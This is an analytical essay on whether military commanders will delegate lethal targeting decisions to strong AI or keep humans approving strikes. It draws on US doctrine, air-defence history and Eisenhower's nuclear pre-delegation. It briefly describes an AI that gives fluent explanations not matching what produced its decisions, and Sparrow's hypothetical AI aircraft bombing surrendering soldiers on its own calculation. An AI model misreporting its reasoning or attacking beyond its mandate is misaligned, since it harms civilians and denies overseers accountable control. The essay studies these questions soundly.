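# Will commanders delegate lethal decisions to strong AI, or use it to coordinate forces while people decide?

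## What it means to delegate a lethal decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance footage, plan supply, steer drones and, in some weapons, select targets. As AI grows more capable, commanders can let it decide whom to attack, or they can use it to coordinate drones and soldiers while a person decides whether to use lethal force. Their choice depends partly on the technology and partly on what officers trust and what their superiors will blame them for.

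A lethal decision is the choice to attack a particular person or object with force that may kill. A commander delegates that decision by authorizing a machine or a subordinate to make it within set limits, without asking each time. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system finds targets or proposes actions but leaves the choice to a person. These definitions become harder to apply when one tries to locate the lethal decision within an attack, because an attack involves many decisions, and people make some of them years before anyone fires.

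### One attack, step by step

US officers describe an attack as a "kill chain" of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes how "engage" and "assess" were added later. The US Army's *Targeting* (2015), a manual for commanders and their staffs, applies the six steps to targets that turn up too late for ordinary planning.

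Suppose a drone over enemy-held territory films a truck under some trees. The truck may be carrying rockets. Software can scan the video and flag the truck. The US military already has a program for studying drone footage, Project Maven, which *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites as an example of non-lethal military AI. In the Army's targeting process, the truck is now an "emerging target". The staff can pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, discard it, put it on a no-strike list, or keep looking. People have already shaped this step, because the commander's guidance determines which kinds of target matter.

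Fixing the truck means identifying it and locating it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. A machine can cross-check pictures, radar and radio emissions faster than a staff can. A person decides whether the evidence is good enough, and under the Army's procedure that person is the operations officer. Someone must also judge whether the truck justifies taking sensors off other work. The staff estimate how long the truck will stay vulnerable, which limits the time for the remaining steps. Tracking is then mostly machine work, since the drone keeps the truck in view and a person only has to decide to leave the drone there.

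The lethal decision is normally made in the target step. The staff choose a weapon, check the rules of engagement and ask who else is nearby, and someone with the authority approves or rejects the attack. Software can rank the weapons, estimate the blast and recommend an answer. People may follow such advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). The whole chain can take just a few minutes, as in the Army's example of a helicopter crew that spots a target while flying home from a mission, reports it and receives approval to attack.

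In the engage step, a machine can time the shot and steer the munition onto the truck. In the assess step, it can compare images from before and after the shot, and a person decides whether to strike again.

So software can do most of the work in all six steps while a person still makes the lethal decision. But that person depends heavily on the find and fix steps, so their approval shows who decided but is weak evidence that the decision was right. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in the same place. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according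 to the research organisation CNA (2018).

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by a person's role in this chain. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. A person out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack once the system is running.

The US C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, is an example of the in-the-loop arrangement. Its radar and computer aim a fast-firing Gatling gun that can engage and destroy targets without human help. Doctrine still requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces, as the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke report in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The Army fielded the gun between 2005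 and 2007, according to its equipment handbook, *Weapon Systems 2011* (2011).

The same handbook lists the C-RAM gun as a land-based version of Phalanx, a gun the US Navy has long carried on its ships. At sea, Phalanx fires on fast incoming objects without human permission (Defense One, 2025). Essentially the same gun works under a different rule on land because officers fear that a stray burst might hit a friendly aircraft near a base, whereas it is unlikely to hit anyone else around a warship in open water.

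The US Army's Patriot missile defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve firing, and an automatic mode, in which it can fire without approval and the crew can only intervene (Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, 2017). The crew may have only seconds between detecting a missile and having to hit it, so it is doubtful how much their power to intervene is worth. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, concedes that human involvement in such systems may be less meaningful than advertised. *Meaning-less Human Control*, Drone Wars UK's survey of 28 air defence systems, is more critical, arguing that these weapons have made a reduced human role in targeting seem normal.

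The clearest case of a weapon with people out of the loop is a Cold War mine, the Mark 60 CAPTOR. The US Navy laid it on the seabed, where it listened for submarines with passive sonar and launched a torpedo when it detected one. Its designers made it ignore surface ships, but nobody chose when it would fire or which submarine it would attack. Scharre hesitates to count mines because they cannot search for targets. He considers the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The Navy designed it to fly to an area where an enemy ship might be, search with its own radar and attack what it found. In Army AL&T's interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he described the general idea as "like a mobile mine that hunts targets on its own".

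### Approval, limits and fielding

Arguments about "human control" often fail to distinguish three decisions made by different people. An officer approves a single attack, such as a strike on a particular truck. A commander sets the limits within which a weapon may attack, for example by allowing it to strike any rocket launcher in a certain valley before dawn. A government decides whether to field the weapon at all. In the United States, this requires senior Pentagon officials to review most new autonomous weapons once before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

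A commander who only sets limits has delegated the lethal decision. The US military's definitions put the boundary in about the right place. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who fires a homing missile at a particular formation has therefore chosen the target, even if the missile sorts out which tank to hit. If the officer instead releases a weapon against any tank of a given model, the officer has chosen only a category, and the weapon selects the targets within it.

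Deveraux disputes this conclusion, arguing that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to release it. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who holds that using the weapon meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if it follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* similarly suggests that setting the parameters is arguably the most consequential human intervention, since it determines how much risk is acceptable.

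They are right about responsibility, and I think most officers would agree that they are also right about where careful thought is most useful. But in one of Deveraux's own scenarios, munitions circle above an enemy supply road with permission to strike wherever three or more vehicles appear together. If three lorries carrying flour come down the road, the commander is responsible for what happens next, but never considered those lorries or chose to attack them.

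Delegation comes in degrees. A weapon restricted for ten minutes to a box a few hundred metres wide, with one enemy battery inside, has almost no choice of target. If the box is wider or stays open for a week, the commander no longer knows what might enter it. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a small search-and-attack munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, but never fielded it. According to Work, whom Deveraux quotes, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

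### The American rule

Directive 3000.09 does not rule out any of this. Its main requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from the directive's first version in 2012 and has been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations, according to an annotated edition by CNAS (2023).

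The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get them approved. But a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further human input. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not cover the CAPTOR.

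Officers have sometimes worked under a tighter rule than the directive. Colonel Marc Pelini, then responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that forces defending against drones did not yet have "the authority to have a human out of the loop" (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). He attributed this to department policy, but it more likely came from the rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the directive. Critics want the stricter rule written into law, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a provision for that purpose (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

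### Command, control and mission command

The two parts of what soldiers call "command and control" can be separated. Command means setting the aims and bearing responsibility for the result. Control means directing the forces, such as deciding which drone goes where, who covers the left flank, and when to fire. A general commands thousands of people but directly controls very few of them. An essay in War on the Rocks applies the same idea to robots, predicting that people will still be in command "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task".

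Mission command makes this work among people. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the method to them. This practice already delegates lethal decisions. Ramos had the authority to order his men to fire, and when it went wrong, he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

In 2019 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a principle Deveraux builds on. An officer who delegates a decision to a lieutenant also passes on a share of the blame. If the officer releases a weapon to make the decision instead, the blame stays with the officer, who therefore has a reason to be cautious however accurate the weapon is.

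Michael, a US Air Force major, argues that the principles of mission command suit autonomous weapons well because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker and put trust at the centre. The analogy is strained for older weapons. A good subordinate uses the purpose of an order to handle unforeseen cases. Commanders could set limits for the CAPTOR mine, but it had only a sonar and a list of sounds, so it could not use an order's purpose in this way.

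### What strong AI adds

Commanders could give that kind of order to strong AI, meaning AI that can plan and carry out long, varied tasks at least as well as a skilled person. As of late 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A battlefield is a harder environment than software, and a model that writes good code may still misjudge what is happening on a street. But much of war is staff work, which is more like software work. Sparrow and Henschke argued in 2023 that AI was advancing faster at choosing routes and ranking targets than robots were at crossing mud or loading weapons.

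Strong AI changes which decisions a commander can delegate. With older automation, people wrote the limits on what a machine could attack, and the machine matched signals against them. A strong AI could draft those limits from the commander's stated purpose and revise them as the battle changed. A commander who accepted each new version without reading it would have delegated the setting of limits as well as the choice of targets.

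It also makes possible a central coordinating AI that combines reports from a whole force and proposes or issues tasks to its drones and soldiers. Such a system could take over much of the control without having authority to attack anyone. Who makes the lethal decision and who runs the battle then become separate questions, and predictions about what commanders will do fall into four views.

Some expect commanders to delegate lethal decisions to AI, because an enemy that doesn't wait for human approval will otherwise shoot first. Others, including Ramos, think people should and will keep making these decisions, at least in ground combat, with AI informing their judgment. In a middle position, a central AI coordinates forces and a person makes each lethal decision. Sparrow and Henschke doubt that people would stay in charge under this arrangement, and expect teams in which AI gives the instructions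 and humans carry them out.

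## The case that commanders will hand the decision over

The forecast that people will stop making lethal decisions is older than today's AI. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that future weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. The US Army War College's journal, Parameters, republished the article in 2011. Later writers called such a war "hyperwar", which a book extract in the defence magazine FORCE defines as conflict with almost no human decision-making.

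Sceptics point out that earlier forecasts of human obsolescence in war failed, but those failures are weak evidence about AI that matches human thinking. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, cites the history of such forecasts and calls reports of man's obsolescence exaggerated. But Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, notes that the stirrup, firearms and even the atomic bomb changed how people fought and left people making all the decisions. AI that matches human thinking could make the decisions itself. The forecast that commanders will delegate should therefore be judged on the reasons for it, which are speed, numbers, lost communications links, rivalry, and care for soldiers and civilians.

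### Speed

Attacks will arrive faster than a person can assess them, and a force that waits for approval will fire too late. Commanders won't accept that, so they will let machines fire without approval. Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, said in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* also records his view that people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene. On that view, a person on the loop has a veto that is too risky to use.

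*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, illustrates the argument with an imagined attack on the destroyer USS Nitze near Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, can fire by itself, but the captain has set it to wait for an operator, as is standard in peacetime. The missiles come in at three times the speed of sound, and the crew has less than five seconds left when it sounds the alarm.

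The story is fiction, but its arithmetic is right. A missile at that speed covers about a kilometre a second. If it flies low, a ship's radar can detect it only once it clears the horizon, perhaps 25 or 30 kilometres away. The crew then has about half a minute to notice it, decide whether it is a threat and shoot it down, with little time for a second try.

Air-defence forces have been adjusting to this kind of time pressure since 1945. CNAS (2021) traces their automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa and then to the threat of Soviet atomic bombers. From the late 1950s, a US system called SAGE combined reports from radars around the edge of the country, tracked aircraft, and showed operators which defences were close enough to intercept them. The operators still gave the order, and because bombers took hours to arrive, the delay mattered little. Missiles left only seconds to respond,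 and the designers of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot included modes that fire without approval. Armed forces have kept those modes for decades, even after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Commanders don't always let automated weapons fire on their own. The captain Montgomery describes keeps Aegis set to require operator approval, because an accidental shot near a Chinese base could start a war. Montgomery thinks this habit is dangerous because crews learn in peacetime to trust human judgment over the machine, then must do the opposite in wartime. In places like the South China Sea, it may be unclear whether they are at peace or at war.

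None of this shows that attacks on people need the same speed. A missile flying at a warship at Mach 3 is almost certainly hostile and has nobody aboard, and the crew can't put off the decision to shoot it down. A man standing beside a truck may be a soldier or a farmer, and he will often still be there a minute later. Most of the work in attacking him is finding out who he is, so skipping a ten-second approval would save little time. Some attacks on people are more urgent, as when a rocket crew may fire and drive off or infantry meet at close range. A commander could make exceptions for these cases and still require approval everywhere else.

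In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, Kendall (2026) rejects the distinction between defence and attack. He points out that an autonomous air-defence system can shoot down an airliner and that most weapons serve both purposes. "Killing is killing," he writes. He is right that calling a weapon defensive doesn't make it safe. But the speed argument depends on the time available, which a commander can estimate for each task whatever the weapon is called.

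ARI, a US advocacy group, sorts attacks this way in a 2026 paper. It asks Congress to require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Time-critical defences would be exempt, so Montgomery's destroyer could fire at once, and operational commanders could get waivers. Where the rule applies, a person could stop an obvious mistake in five seconds but probably couldn't discover a subtle one.

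### Numbers and lost links

Armies expect to own far more armed machines than they have operators. Each approval takes somebody's attention, and a machine contributes nothing while it waits for approval. This argument from numbers implies that commanders will stop requiring approvals.

Each of the US Army's experimental Robotic Combat Vehicles needs a gunner and a driver, who work remotely, according to Breaking Defense. A force built this way needs just as many people. In virtual wargames, the Army and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, have given a company of 200 to 300 soldiers a large number of drones and ground robots that can do much more by themselves. The biggest obstacle in these wargames may be soldiers who insist on micromanaging the machines.

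But software can take over driving the robots while people still approve the attacks. The number of people needed for that depends on how often the machines find something to attack. Suppose a force has 500 drones and each finds a target once every ten hours. One busy officer could handle the resulting 50 decisions an hour, spending a minute on each. If each drone instead finds a target every ten minutes, there are 50 decisions a minute, and the force needs 50 officers doing nothing else. The argument from numbers is therefore weak for patrols but strong for massed attacks, when the targets all appear at once.

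The lost-link argument applies however many officers are available. Enemies will jam radio links, and Michael describes adversaries as already focused on denying and degrading communications. A weapon that needs approval to attack is useless without a link, and links will be lost in the places the enemy defends best. So the commander will authorise the weapon to attack in advance. ARI, which opposes unrestricted autonomy, calls this the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate loop.

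ARI objects that a lost link also removes the means of recalling the weapon. If the weapon starts attacking the wrong things, people can't stop it and may not know it is happening. AI models are also unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly with pictures of Russia or Germany.

The argument also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. If an officer picks a particular rocket launcher and the link then fails, the weapon is finishing an attack that a person chose. The problem arises only with targets that the weapon finds after losing contact. In those cases, the commander can have it return or accept losing it. Kendall himself argues that forces can sacrifice unmanned systems for a tactical advantage. If drones are that expendable, a commander can tolerate wasting one, but not all of them on the morning of an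 offensive. A commander who expects that will be much more tempted to let them attack what they find.

### Rivalry

Kendall worried about rivals long before he told an audience that a human in the loop would lose. As the Pentagon's acquisition chief, he said the United States would keep human control of lethal weapons but its adversaries might not (*Battlefield Transformations*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He told Breaking Defense (2016) that a force that worries less about killing civilians can decide faster. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the choice the "Terminator Conundrum" and asked "who wants to cross it first?"

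The argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a side that delegates lethal decisions gains an edge over a side that doesn't. Delegating then gives a side an advantage if its enemy holds back, and spares it a disadvantage if its enemy delegates. Both sides therefore delegate, even though both might prefer that neither did.

An enforceable treaty could break this logic, but Kendall doesn't expect one. He argues that the difference between human control and full autonomy is a trigger, which in a modern weapon is a switch, probably a digital one some distance from the warhead. A state could sign a ban, keep a person at the switch during inspections, and add software that can close it automatically. Inspectors would need detailed designs and very intrusive access to find that software, and states won't grant either. Kendall also reports that representatives of several liberal democracies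 have publicly said they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled countries will.

Rivalry is a good explanation for why states build weapons that can fire automatically, but a weaker one for why commanders would let them. The US Navy built an air-defence system that can fire automatically, but in peacetime it keeps a person in charge of it. Rivalry could lead every major army to build such systems without anyone turning on automatic firing until a war goes badly.

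The dilemma also arises only if delegation brings an advantage, and a weapon that hits its own side's vehicles brings none. Part of the advantage Kendall described in 2016 came from caring less about civilians. An army that cares about civilians can gain that part by automating only if its machines are good at telling civilians from soldiers.

### Soldiers and civilians

Supporters of delegation think machines will be good at making lethal decisions. Commanders have a duty to protect their soldiers, and machines can go where soldiers would die. If machines also make fewer mistakes than frightened people, then requiring a human to decide would lead to more deaths among both soldiers and civilians, so a conscientious commander will let the machines decide.

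Burgoon (2018), in *Weapons of Automated Destruction and the Moral Duty to Protect Warfighters*, expects the first such weapons to be sentries in areas closed to civilians, such as the Korean Demilitarized Zone, and thinks mobile versions may be ready to accompany troops by 2050. Kendall bases his case on a point his late friend Major General Bob Scales used to make, that a basic part of the infantry's job is to walk down a trail towards the enemy and draw fire. Kendall once gathered generals at the Pentagon to find a way to end this practice, but they made little progress, and he now thinks the solution is cheap, expendable machines.

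People make serious mistakes about whom to attack, so the standard AI has to beat is low. CNA describes troops who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew that attacked a convoy carrying women and children because it thought it was preventing an attack. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003. In Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*, Kendall concludes that AI should decide whom to kill once it is better than people at making that decision. He adds that "you got to be confident of that", and wants the machine to start out better than a person on that person's best day.

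His examples don't justify the confidence. He flew in an F-16 under AI control and judged it as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. Whenever the fight sank to the 10,000-foot safety floor, the AI climbed and resumed the manoeuvre. The flight tested the AI's flying, not its ability to identify targets. He also finds it easy to imagine AI performing perfectly on a rifle range with pop-up targets. It probably would, but a rifle range has no civilians who could be mistaken for fighters. CNA's cases show that people often misidentify targets. To show that a machine would do better, somebody has to test it on hard cases, such as farmers with sickles or people in ditches, in the country where the war is.

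The argument about protecting soldiers has a different weakness, which is that a remotely operated robot keeps them just as safe as an autonomous one. A machine can do the dangerous job of walking down the trail while a person a few miles away decides whether to shoot. The duty to protect troops therefore supports using unmanned weapons, but it supports delegating the decision to shoot only where there are too few operators or no working link.

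Machines may be safer for civilians because they don't fear for their lives. A robot can hold its fire until it is sure, or until somebody shoots at it, where a nineteen-year-old soldier might not. But this is in some tension with the speed argument, because a robot that can wait also has time to get a decision from a person.

### The machine as a subordinate

Commanders already let lieutenants in their twenties make lethal decisions under a set of rules, knowing that some will make terrible mistakes. If a machine has passed harder tests than those lieutenants did and works under the same rules, giving it the same authority looks like an extension of what commanders already do. In one respect the machine is easier to trust, because engineers can run it through the same ambush ten thousand times and count the errors.

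In a paper that the Association of the United States Army summarises, Robert Bunker doubts that mission command carries over so easily to machines. Its theorists never imagined armed robots, and he writes that machines don't "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". A lieutenant understands the purpose of an order, and the commander can question the lieutenant afterwards and have them punished.

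Strong AI can work out what an order is meant to achieve, which older weapons could not, but it may not act on that purpose reliably. Its decisions are also harder to investigate. After a bad shot by an older system such as Patriot, engineers could in principle trace the rule that caused it, because people wrote the rules. ARI points out that nobody writes a trained model's decision rules, and its designers may be unable to read them. A strong AI will produce a fluent explanation if an investigator asks for one, but that explanation may not match what produced the decision.

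Kendall agrees that machines cannot be punished. "You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people," he said in 2023. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. Kendall would extend the legal duty to designers, testers, buyers and political leaders, with strict liability in some cases. He also suggests making one official responsible for certifying that a weapon complies with the law, much as officials certify that aircraft are fit to fly.

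He intends this as a restraint, but it could also make delegation more attractive. An officer who releases a certified weapon within its approved limits can point to the certificate instead of taking the blame alone. Armies are good at certifying weapons, and many commanders would probably find a certificate more reassuring than a philosophical argument.

The analogy with lieutenants leaves out scale. Lieutenants make different mistakes at different times, but thousands of copies of one AI model share the same faults, so an error that would have been a disaster for one platoon can recur along a whole front before anyone notices the pattern. A commander who would trust one copy as much as a lieutenant still has reason to hesitate before trusting thousands.

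### Eisenhower's advance authority

The best-documented case of letting subordinates make an enormous lethal decision is Cold War pre-delegation, in which President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few US commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons without asking him. He began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of US territory and later accepted broader instructions, which were published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). The authority went to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. It applied to major attacks on the United States or its forces when there was no time or no way to reach the president, and it lapsed as soon as anyone could reach him or a successor.

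Eisenhower worried about loose wording. He thought giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want anyone to take it on "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. He asked the deputy secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Records at the National Security Archive show that he also opposed letting the commanders pass the authority down, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without a president's specific approval.

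The commanders' freedom depended on the target. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, explained the rules in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). Commanders could strike military targets in the air or at sea without contacting the president if the United States faced an air or space attack, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, and the delay would let the attack through. They had to make every effort to reach him before retaliating against the Soviet Union or answering a major assault on US forces abroad. Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons on military forces alone was "a very much less serious matter". That freedom covered many warheads, since US plans for stopping bombers involved thousands of air-defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive's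 *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

In both missile defence and pre-delegation, leaders gave up the decision because an attack would leave them little time. Eisenhower also feared losing contact with his forces. In both cases, leaders allowed the most freedom where the targets were of a narrow type and far from civilians, such as a missile closing on a ship or a bomber high in the air.

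Eisenhower's example is weaker as a precedent for trusting machines. He delegated to senior officers whom he could choose, brief and dismiss, and they never used the authority, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The instructions also had a serious flaw. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that until October 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied whichever country was responsible, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson "This was dangerous," and Johnson changed the orders.

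A general might have refused to destroy a country that had done nothing, while older automation would have followed the written rule. A strong AI might also refuse, but few commanders would adopt a plan that relied on it to disobey them at the right moment.

Pre-delegation also shows that official statements about who may order an attack can be false. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject during the 1964 election, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. He left the denial uncorrected even after Bundy advised him to make a statement. A government that had already authorized machines to attack in an emergency would have similar reasons to keep quiet, and software with that authority is much easier to hide than instructions to generals.

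Strong AI would change the condition about narrow targets more than the others. Designers limited older weapons to attacking missiles, radars and submarines partly because sensors and software could recognise little else. If AI can reliably tell a rocket launcher from a lorry carrying flour, commanders can add rocket launchers to the list of permitted targets, then supply trucks, then men with rifles, citing jamming and time pressure each time. On land, Adams's forecast is most likely to come true through a series of such additions, each of which seems small to the officer who approves it.

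## The case that commanders will keep the decision

An officer has to approve each addition to the list of permitted targets, and may refuse even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. The officer will have to answer for an attack nobody can fully explain, and the harm from one bad attack can outweigh the good from many successful ones. Officers also want to protect their careers, and they prefer equipment whose faults they know.

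### Who answers for the machine's choice

Robert Sparrow, one of the two philosophers who expect AI to end up giving the instructions, made the best-known argument about responsibility. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has identified them correctly. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten the enemy's other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

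The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. If the system learns from experience, it will make choices that the programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The usual view is that the officer who ordered the mission is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Armies assign responsibility for stray artillery shells this way, since whoever orders the fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison works for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they can choose targets, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

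The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could punish it only if we would take its suffering seriously and owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can't bear moral responsibility for what they do but act independently enough that their commanders don't control them. He also holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death. So using such weapons is unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who answers for something they couldn't control.

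Filler replies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in responsibility comes from institutions failing to assign it. The US Navy relieves a captain whose ship has a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep, because command includes building a crew that acts well without constant supervision. By the same rule, a commander who authorises a weapon answers for what it does. An AI system's logs may make it easier to reconstruct what the commander knew. Strict liability, which Kendall favours in some cases, would remove the need to prove fault. A general could also agree in advance to answer for everything the machines do.

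These replies establish who takes the blame, but not that the blame is fair. The captain could train the watch officers, question them and replace the bad ones, and knew roughly how they would behave. Filler partly concedes the point, since he thinks a commander can't lawfully use a system whose behaviour nobody can reliably understand in the conditions at hand. A rule that guarantees the officer will take the blame also gives the officer more reason to leave the weapon off.

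Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, suggest a more lenient rule. Nalin commands an Italian infantry battalion and Tripodi teaches ethics at the US Marine Corps University. They want armies to classify AI systems by the missions they suit. If the chain of command picks the right system for a mission and the system still does something terrible, they would treat the result like an honest human mistake. The chain of command would be responsible if it deliberately picked a different system. Like Kendall's certificate, this rule would reassure officers, but it might leave victims' families with nobody to hold responsible, which is the other half of Sparrow's dilemma.

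### Strikes that senior officers reserve

Armed forces already withhold some lethal decisions from competent officers. According to Just Security, the US military's standing rules of engagement normally reserve certain weapons and tactics for higher levels of command unless those levels delegate them. A former Navy lawyer who advised on airstrikes writes in Lawfare that real operations are not so different from a film scene in which a commander learns that the likely collateral damage puts a strike above her authority.

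The rules were especially tight for US drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm the target's identity, and no intelligence could contradict it. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve the strike, and a single objection stopped it.

Leaders accept these delays because one wrong attack can change a war. In February 1991, US aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners had taken for a command post, and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. American leaders then required senior approval for targets in the city and bombed it far less. West's *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* examines the attack to help later staffs plan for the effects on civilians.

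Good average performance may not persuade a general to delegate lethal decisions. Suppose a machine would reduce the number of wrong strikes from twenty in a thousand to ten. The general would also want to know what those ten would hit, because hitting ten empty sheds would matter much less than hitting one crowded shelter. Senior officers have limited time, and they can spend it on the few strikes that could cause a disaster by requiring their own approval for those. They will be slow to hand those decisions to a machine.

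The practice is weaker evidence about ordinary strikes. When US or partner forces were in imminent danger, a regional command could typically authorise a defensive strike without asking the White House, even under the older rules. Senior officers have also passed authority down during wars. From late 2015, the Pentagon gave Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war against Islamic State, more authority over strikes that might kill civilians. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that fleeting targets could escape in the time it took to ask US Central Command for approval. MacFarland's deputy could also approve these strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*.

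The number of civilian casualties those officers could accept depended on the target's value and location. Forces News reported that the limit could reach ten in several areas. The riskiest missions still went to the White House.

### Cheap prediction and human judgment

The sliding scale includes how much civilian harm a target is worth, which no sensor can measure. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay base their case for the importance of humans in war on this kind of choice. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes good data and human judgment more valuable.

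They use "prediction" to mean using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a shape under some trees is a rocket launcher. They use "judgment" to mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Lindsay gives an example in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and dislike carrying one.

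When AI makes prediction easier, armies make far more predictions and need more judgment to decide what to do about each one. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make an earlier version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They expect full automation where data is plentiful and the aims are clear, as in much of logistics. Where the aims are clear but the data is poor, they consider automation risky because, for example, a weapon could fire on the wrong people. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, which usually combine poor data with difficult judgment.

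A case from Nalin and Tripodi shows that predicting the outcomes of a strike is different from judging whether to carry it out. A munition is about to destroy a radar station when a car carrying a family drives past. Suppose there are four people in the car, and the AI estimates a 70 percent chance that an immediate strike would kill them all. Waiting forty seconds would let the car get clear but give the radar a 10 percent chance of escaping. Striking now would therefore kill 2.8 civilians on average and raise the chance of destroying the radar from 90 to 100 percent.

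Let V be the value of destroying the radar, with the harm of one civilian death counted as 1. Striking now is worthwhile only if 0.1 × V is greater than 2.8, so V must be more than 28. A commander might think V is that high if the radar is about to guide missiles onto several crowded transport aircraft. If nobody will fly near the radar until tomorrow, the commander should wait. The AI's predictions about the car and the radar are the same in both cases.

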